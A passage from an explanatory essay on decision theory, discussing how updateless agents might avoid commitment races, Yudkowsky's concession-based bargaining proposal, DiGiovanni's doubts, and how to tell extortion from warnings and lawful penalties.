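Updateless agents might avoid such races because they don't need to rush. Even after learning what an opponent has done, they can follow the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. They can also use what they have learned since, provided that policy would have allowed it. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent foolish commitments, such as those an agent makes only because it hasn't thought of a fair compromise.

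But the other side's demand is information that an updateless agent may have reason to ignore, because an agent that adjusts to demands invites them. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are back in a game of chicken in which neither can see the other, and each relies on its initial beliefs. With the payoffs above, driving straight on is better for a driver who thinks the other is more than about 95 per cent likely to swerve. Two drivers with different histories might each start out 96 per cent sure that the other will swerve. Each expects to average 0.8 by driving on and −0.04 by swerving, so both drive on and get −100.

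One reply is that highly capable agents would reason alike. If each knows that the other will reach the same conclusion, it can rule out the outcomes in which only one drives on, and both will choose an option that works for both. DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory is enough for this. Two agents can accept the same theory and still differ in how they describe the problem, what evidence they notice and which shortcuts they take. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and a strategy that works best against timid opponents may be disastrous against stubborn ones.

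Another reply is that the agents could agree on something better than a fight. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent whose fair offer is rejected should make further offers, each worse for both sides. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to each, it might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. The other side does the same, starting from its own idea of fairness, until their offers meet. Neither gains by exaggerating what it thinks is fair, because each concession gives the other side less than the fair deal would have.

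DiGiovanni agrees that this would work if both agents adopted it, but thinks an aggressive agent might decline to adopt it if it believes its opponent will back down to avoid a war. If the procedure made war impossible, the opponent would have less to fear and might demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would be hard for anyone else to check what it would have demanded without the procedure.

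DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, but this is not guaranteed. A policy of refusing threats works well against threateners who study their targets and believe what they find, but a target that refuses a threatener already committed to punishing will suffer the punishment.

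### Extortion and enforcement

A sensible policy of refusal can't apply to every unwelcome consequence of one's choices. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him should get out of the way, since it would roll whether or not he was disposed to move. A homeowner should also take a bank seriously when it says it will repossess her house if she stops paying the mortgage. This is a warning, because the bank recovers its money by selling the house and would repossess it even if she were known to be stubborn.

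The mechanical blackmailer is different because she would not have started the program if she had expected the target to refuse. This suggests that a target should ask whether the other party would still impose the harm on someone it knew would not give in. If the other party would, refusing gains nothing, but otherwise refusing may prevent the threat.

Threateners can try to disguise why they can't relent. A firm can send a junior employee who has no authority to negotiate, so that arguing with him is useless. But the firm chose to send him, and it may have done so because it expected people to give in to someone who can't bargain. The target therefore needs to know why the other party can't relent, but it may not be able to find out.

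Criminal penalties are a harder case. Imprisoning a thief costs the public money and can't undo the theft, so the threat of prison is usually a threat in Schelling's sense, and someone who refused to give in to any such threat would ignore it. But courts imprison thieves whether or not prison could have deterred them, partly to deter others, and a thief can't steal from the public while he is locked up. Suppose he would gain $1,000 from a theft, and prison would be as bad for him as losing $50,000. If one thief in ten goes to prison, his expected loss from prison is equivalent to $5,000. Refusing to be deterred would be worthwhile only if his reputation for it cut his chance of prison below 2 per cent, and it probably won't. Under functional decision theory, as under causal decision theory, he should therefore obey the law.

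A legislator who wants to deter anyone has to punish even adults who have resolved to ignore the law. If the law excused them, anyone could escape punishment by making the same resolution, or by pretending to. Such an adult might appeal to Bentham, who thought that the law shouldn't punish people whom the prospect of punishment can't influence, but Bentham was thinking of small children, who can't help being unaffected by it.

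If everyone refused to give in, penalties would deter nobody, and a government that punished only to deter would have no reason to impose them. People would be free of unjust levies, but they would also lose the laws that protect them from theft and violence. Most people would presumably rather keep those laws, so they need a policy of resisting some penalties and yielding to others.

One way for a target to decide is to give in whenever obeying leaves it with at least what it considers a fair share, and to refuse larger demands often enough to make them unprofitable. By this standard, people who benefit from a law against theft should obey it, even though the state backs it with a threat. They might resist a dictator who demands half their income for himself, though anyone who refuses alone will probably be punished as an example to the others.

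This standard requires a view about what each side is entitled to, which neither causal nor functional decision theory provides. In the entry game, the entrant may call the incumbent's threat extortion, because the incumbent is threatening a ruinous fight to keep a market that should be open to everyone. The incumbent may reply that the market was its own, and that a rival committed to entering whatever the incumbent does is threatening the same fight to get a share of it. The payoffs are the same under both descriptions, but each firm concludes that it is the one that should refuse.
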